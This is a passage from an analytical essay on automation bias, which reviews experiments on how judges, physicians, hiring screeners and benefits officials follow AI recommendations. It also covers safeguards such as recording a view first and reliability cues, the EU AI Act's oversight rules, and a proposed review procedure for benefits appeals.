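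The participants in those two experiments were not working officials. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert to it. The Virginia judges' decisions, which were harsher towards black defendants than the score recommended, are closer to real-world evidence of a similar problem, but the judges may have been responding to facts about the cases that the researchers studying them couldn't see.

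### Choosing between equal candidates

AI's influence was much stronger in an experiment on hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people from an online panel chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so a careful participant would pick both men from one group and one from the other.

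Participants first chose without AI and then saw recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. The AI was simulated, but the researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. The results for high-status jobs were:

| Recommendations | Chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 48.8% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75.0% |
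| Recommended only white candidates | 90.4% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25.0% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 9.3% |

The moderately biased AI favoured white candidates about 74 percent of the time on average, and participants chose white candidates at almost exactly the same rate. Participants resisted the extremely biased versions only slightly.

Without AI, each qualified candidate had about a 75 percent chance of an interview, whatever his race. When the AI recommended only white candidates, their chance rose to about 95 percent, while that of non-white men with equally good résumés fell to about 55 percent. The 90 percent figure is not the white candidates' share of the interviews, because every valid set of choices included at least one person from each group.

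The researchers made the candidates equally qualified so that any racial difference in participants' choices would have to come from the recommendations. This also made the recommendations unusually easy to follow, because a participant with two equally good résumés has to break the tie somehow and doesn't get a worse candidate by following the AI. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's recommendation. But many real applicants are close to equal, and a bias that only affects close decisions is hard to detect, because each choice looks defensible by itself and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

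Participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant were only partly protected from their influence, and often chose differently after seeing them. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though most participants had little. They may also have been less careful than professional recruiters. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15 percent of the original trials, and the researchers excluded those trials.

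Employers usually rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their findings suggest that a reviewer would pass on much of the software's bias. The effect could also help non-white applicants, since recommendations in their favour shifted choices just as strongly. An AI that corrected for an employer's prejudice might therefore make hiring fairer.

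### Why the influence varies

Biased recommendations shifted the résumé screeners' choices by 40 percentage points, while a risk score made a difference of less than six points in how often the Wisconsin judge's decisions matched its recommendations. The two measures differ, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

The setting may explain some of this, since the screeners were online panel members with nothing at stake, while the judge decided real cases. Numbers can also influence legal professionals in experiments, as when the German participants moved their sentences towards the number they rolled on dice. But the setting can't be the whole explanation. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants who predicted whether defendants would reoffend changed their answers in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

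A better explanation is how much other information people have. The participants in that laboratory experiment had made a prediction before they received the advice. Bail judges hear from the prosecutor, see the defendant and have habits formed over hundreds of cases, so one more number is only one of many influences on their decisions. The résumé screeners had four minutes, no history with the job and candidates whom the researchers had made as equal as possible.

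Whether judges use an output also depends on how much work it saves them. A bail decision can take minutes, and a risk score gives the judge one more thing to consider. A draft order or a summary of a long file saves an overworked judge hours of reading and writing, which is a strong reason to use it. The Pakistani judges had such a reason, but those who got the assistant without targeted training used it far less, so the saving also has to be easy to obtain.

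If these explanations are right, the benefits official is more easily influenced than a bail judge, because he sees the draft before he has formed a view and rejecting it takes far more work. He is most likely to follow the draft in a close case, where a slight influence can change the outcome and nobody is likely to discover that it did.

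## Which safeguards work, and who answers for the judgement

Nobody is likely to discover a wrong refusal once the official has signed it, so a safeguard has to work before he signs. Some safeguards keep the AI's output from shaping his view too early, and others help him tell when the output is wrong. Both kinds can also make people reject good advice, so a fair test has to count those rejections and the extra time taken, as well as the errors avoided.

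### Recording a view first

A person who has already written down an answer can compare it with the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's verdicts alongside each X-ray. The others recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's verdicts.

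Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdicts agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. That protected them from its mistakes but also made them miss good advice, since this AI was more accurate than they were. But radiologists who saw the verdicts from the start gained only marginally in accuracy, because they adopted the AI's errors too. Answering first took no extra time. An unexpected drawback was that radiologists who had answered first and then disagreed with the AI were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

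The trial of US physicians by Everett and colleagues also found no significant difference in overall scores between physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis and those who saw it first. The first group took an average of 688 seconds per case and the second took 631, a gap that could be due to chance.

There is little evidence that recording a view before seeing the AI's output makes people more accurate. A better reason to do it is that it leaves a record. If the benefits official writes "grant" and then signs a refusal after reading the AI's draft, a reviewer can ask what changed his mind. But this adds more work for the official than for a radiologist, who has to look at the X-ray anyway. To form a view, the official would have to read much of a 140-page file, and the agency bought the tool to save him that reading.

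### Showing when the AI is likely to be wrong

An official who knows where the AI is weak loses very little by following it elsewhere. A case-specific signal is meant to provide that knowledge. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested one such signal.

Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the advice for three cases. They randomly assigned the physicians to see the advice alone or with a two-part cue. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second part rated the advice on each case with a number and a red, orange or green light. This rating was the average of ratings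 by three language models from different families.

Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored those with the cue 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, faulty advice had lowered scores by 14 points. The cue may therefore recover about half of such a loss, but the comparison is loose because the two trials used different models.

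The interval also allows for a benefit too small to matter much. Because the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, they don't show how the cue helped. If it worked only by exposing errors, the gain on the three faulty cases was about 15 points. But green or orange lights may also have encouraged physicians to use the correct advice. Every physician in the cue group got both the benchmark figure and the case-specific rating, so the trial can't show which mattered more. I expect the case-specific rating did, and the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing.

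The cue is itself an AI output, so a physician who trusts the light is relying on several AI systems instead of one. In Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, the three raters are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which also wrote the advice. The light was to be red if the raters' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only at 100 percent, and orange in between. If all three models make the same mistake, a wrong diagnosis could get a green light, and the physician might then be worse off than with no light. A planted error may also be easier for a model to detect than a real one, because it isn't a mistake the model would have made.

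Errors were far more common in the trial than they should be in practice, which makes any warning look more reliable. Suppose a light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the light flags 450, of which 400 (89 percent) are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 135, of which 40 (30 percent) are wrong. Doctors who learn that seven red lights in ten are false alarms may stop looking at them.

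One simpler signal is highlighting the words a model generated with the least confidence. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance when people searched for information. Readers can misunderstand the highlighting, though, because it shows uncertainty about word choice, not about the claim. It could mark "quit" because "left" was almost as likely, yet leave a wrong date unmarked. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, so software that pointed these out might also help.

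### Forced pauses and explanations

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty decisions. Researchers call the software equivalent a cognitive forcing function. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), some versions make users consider alternatives or give a reason for accepting the AI's suggestion.

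*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared forcing with explanations. Its 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right for three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it or give their own answer first.

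| | No AI | Explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped considerably when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which suggests that it reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The figures imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with explanations and 67 percent with forcing. If those rates held for other AI systems, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is very rough because the five-point loss could be partly chance, but forcing may still make people less accurate when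 they use a reliable AI.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking also seemed to benefit more, although they presumably need the least help. Forcing doesn't always work, even when the advice is bad. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

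Explanations are supposed to help people check an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which misleading explanations lowered performance even when the AI's suggestions were correct. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), showing the AI's intermediate steps helped on difficult tasks with misleading advice, but it could also make people trust the AI less in general.

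This is a reason to give the official page references rather than paragraphs of reasoning. If the summary states that the worker missed two shifts and links to page 31, he can check that in seconds. If it gives three fluent sentences on why her reasons don't amount to good cause, he has to redo the analysis to know whether the argument is right.

### Training and second readers

Training is the most commonly proposed safeguard, but the evidence that it protects against errors is weak. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, faulty advice lowered even trained physicians' scores. Training may do more to improve how people use a tool, as it did for the Pakistani judges. General warnings did not help people writing with biased assistants. Puzzle solvers got better at rejecting wrong answers when they received money and feedback, but officials rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

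A second reader who has not seen the AI's output could catch errors the first reader picked up from it. This safeguard doesn't seem to have been tested directly with AI advice, but an example shows why it could help. Suppose an AI tool drafts decisions on workers' appeals and wrongly refuses 100 of them, and an official signs 60 of those refusals. A colleague who reads only the files, decides 80 percent of such appeals correctly and makes mistakes unrelated to the official's would disagree with 48 of the 60. A colleague who also read the drafts, and was as easily persuaded as the official, would disagree with 24, or fewer if the same drafts tended to persuade them both.

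A second reader has to read each file in full, and somebody has to settle the disagreements. This isn't always the best use of the time. In the Swedish screening trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with much less work. An agency could have second readers decide only a random sample of appeals. If it handles 100,000 appeals a year, samples one in ten and allows 90 minutes for each sampled appeal, it would need 15,000 hours a year, or about nine full-time officials.

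### Whose reasons are they?

Even if an official's decisions are accurate, one might doubt that they are really his. The argument goes like this:

1. A professional who decides a case must be able to give their own reasons.
2. If an AI output set the options and the framing, those reasons may be ones the professional adopted afterwards.
3. So signing off on the output is not enough to make the judgement theirs.

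The first premise is plausible for officials and judges, because the person who loses needs to know the reasons in order to challenge them. It seems right if an official's "own reasons" are reasons that he has tested against the evidence and is prepared to defend. It doesn't matter much who thought of them first. Requiring the official to have thought of them himself would be too strong, because judges often adopt arguments from lawyers' briefs, and this is generally accepted.

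On that reading, the problem with adopting reasons afterwards is that the test may never happen. Suppose the draft states that the worker made no attempt to keep her day shifts. The official finds this persuasive and could sincerely defend it to anyone who asked. But it is false, because she sent an email asking to stay on days. He doesn't know the email exists, so he lacks the evidence that would defeat his reason.

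One objection is that judges have always relied on clerks, and doctors on colleagues. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge in Colorado, describes how judges rely on clerks. A law clerk prepares the judge for a case by writing a briefing called a bench memo. The clerk goes through the file, decides how to state the issues, puts the events in order and picks the legal authorities to rely on. The judge accepts much of this without examining each choice, and "the clerk's initial thinking dissolves into the memo". By the time the judge sits down to decide, "much of the deciding has already happened". Dominguez Braswell calls the clerk's choices micro-judgments and says that no judge could reconstruct all of them later.

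I think the objector's account shows that AI did not create the problem, so anyone who accepts a clerk's bench memo can't reject an AI memo merely because someone else did the framing. But it also shows that a signature was never enough, because a judge who signs a clerk's draft without looking at the record has the same gap in her reasons as the official.

Unlike a chatbot, a judge's clerk can lose his job for careless work. If the judge asks what he left out of a memo, he may also remember. A chatbot can answer the same question, but its answer is a new output that may have little to do with how it wrote the memo. Clerks also have different blind spots from one another, while a popular model could bring the same one to thousands of cases.

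An AI agent's legal research may be easier to inspect than a law clerk's, because the agent can leave a record of its searches, while a clerk's reading rarely leaves a comparable one. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had an AI agent analyse objections to a federal agency's decision, from a docket with 88,800 public comments. The agent produced a structured memo with citations in 18 minutes. The record showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, so it could have missed an important objection. A judge would have had to check the searches to learn this, because it wasn't apparent from the memo.

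Braswell further proposes that AI could expose a judge's own micro-judgments. It might record the judge's first instinct and show it to her at the end, or put her framing of the issue next to each party's. Braswell acknowledges that such checkpoints need validation and could reinforce a first instinct instead of testing it. That worry seems realistic, given the radiologists who rarely revised their provisional answers.

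Whether an official relies on a clerk's work or an AI's, the judgement becomes his own when he has looked for the evidence that would change it. Whether he can do so depends partly on other people. If an agency gives him 30 minutes for a 140-page file, he has about 13 seconds a page. He still answers for what he signs, but the agency should answer for the pace it set, and the supplier for any slant it knew about and didn't correct.

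### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), providers must supply such a system so that its overseers can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to over-rely on the system.

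None of these rules applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was last updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The evidence for these demands is uneven. Awareness has the least support, since the warnings failed and trained physicians still followed incorrect advice. The power to override is necessary but not sufficient, because participants in nearly all of these experiments were free to reject the advice and often didn't. Help with interpreting the output works when it makes the output easy to check. Understanding a system's limitations is most useful when it covers the particular case, and the trial with the coloured lights gives some support for this.

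Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the organisation using the system controls much of what causes it, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to competent people and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. They argue that Article 26 should be read as covering it anyway. They also warn that providers may try to meet the awareness duty by just adding a notice, or may lead people to distrust good output.

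Breaches would be hard to prove. One bad decision can't show that an official was biased towards the machine, and legal proceedings often have no independent right answer to compare it with. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A tool with a warning banner and an override button could pass a checklist even if its users approved every output. Technical standards might eventually specify which test is needed, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

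The EU AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. It doesn't require either person to work without seeing the match, and it has no two-person rule for decisions about benefits.

Article 14 may not apply to a summary tool at all. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, treats a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefits. But it exempts a system that only summarises medical reports for a healthcare benefits decision, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. The Commission's guidelines on this classification were still a draft under consultation when McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* described them. By analogy, a tool that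 gives the official a draft decision and risk score would probably be high-risk, but one that gives him only a summary might not be. The exemption assumes he will read the file, even though a good summary tempts him not to.

Guidance for professionals mostly tells them to make the decisions themselves and check the AI's output. Ho and Martin report that an internal task force of the US federal judiciary issued nonpublic interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. In a survey of 112 judges, about 20 percent prohibited AI in chambers, 18 percent discouraged it and nearly a quarter had no official policy. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much US lawyers should check depends on the tool and the task. The US Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI.

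Checking citations catches invented cases but not real ones that the AI omitted. The rule against delegating core functions has a similar weakness, since a judge can keep the final decision and still take the chronology, the issues and the authorities from AI. A ban on AI avoids this if people obey it, but gives up the benefits. Ho and Martin also point out that even an ordinary Google search now returns AI overviews.

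### A procedure for the benefits appeal

The agency could combine these safeguards as follows. "Tested" means an experiment has measured the step's effect on people using AI, though none of the experiments involved benefits officials.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the summary, score and draft closed. Read both sides' statements and the list of documents in the file. | Reasonable |
| 2. Record a provisional decision and the main reason for it, without showing them to the AI. | Tested: weakens the pull of right and wrong advice alike, with no clear gain in accuracy |
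| 3. Open the summary and follow its page links for every fact that matters. | Partly tested: explanations help when checking is easy |
| 4. Compare the summary with the list of documents, and open any relevant document it leaves out. | Reasonable |
| 5. Look at a reliability rating for this particular draft, then read the draft. | Tested in one trial, with doctors and planted errors |
| 6. If the final decision differs from the provisional one, write down the evidence that changed it. | Reasonable: forcing methods have mixed results |
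| 7. Have a colleague who has seen no AI output decide a random sample of appeals. | Reasonable |
| 8. Mix in some closed appeals with known answers, and tell officials how they did. | Partly tested: feedback and payment together helped with puzzles |

The provisional decision in step 2 rests on a partial reading, so the official should treat it as a note to himself and expect to change it. Otherwise he may defend it against a correct draft. The agency should also use the closed appeals from step 8 to count how often officials reject correct drafts. If they reject many more than before, the procedure is causing some workers to lose benefits that the tool would have correctly awarded.

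Reading the statements and checking the list might add 20 or 30 minutes to each appeal, which would use up much of the time the tool saves. An agency that can't carry out every step should probably keep step 4, even though nobody has tested it. A coloured light or a forced pause might have made the official more suspicious of the draft, but only the list of documents would have shown him that there was an email on page 112.
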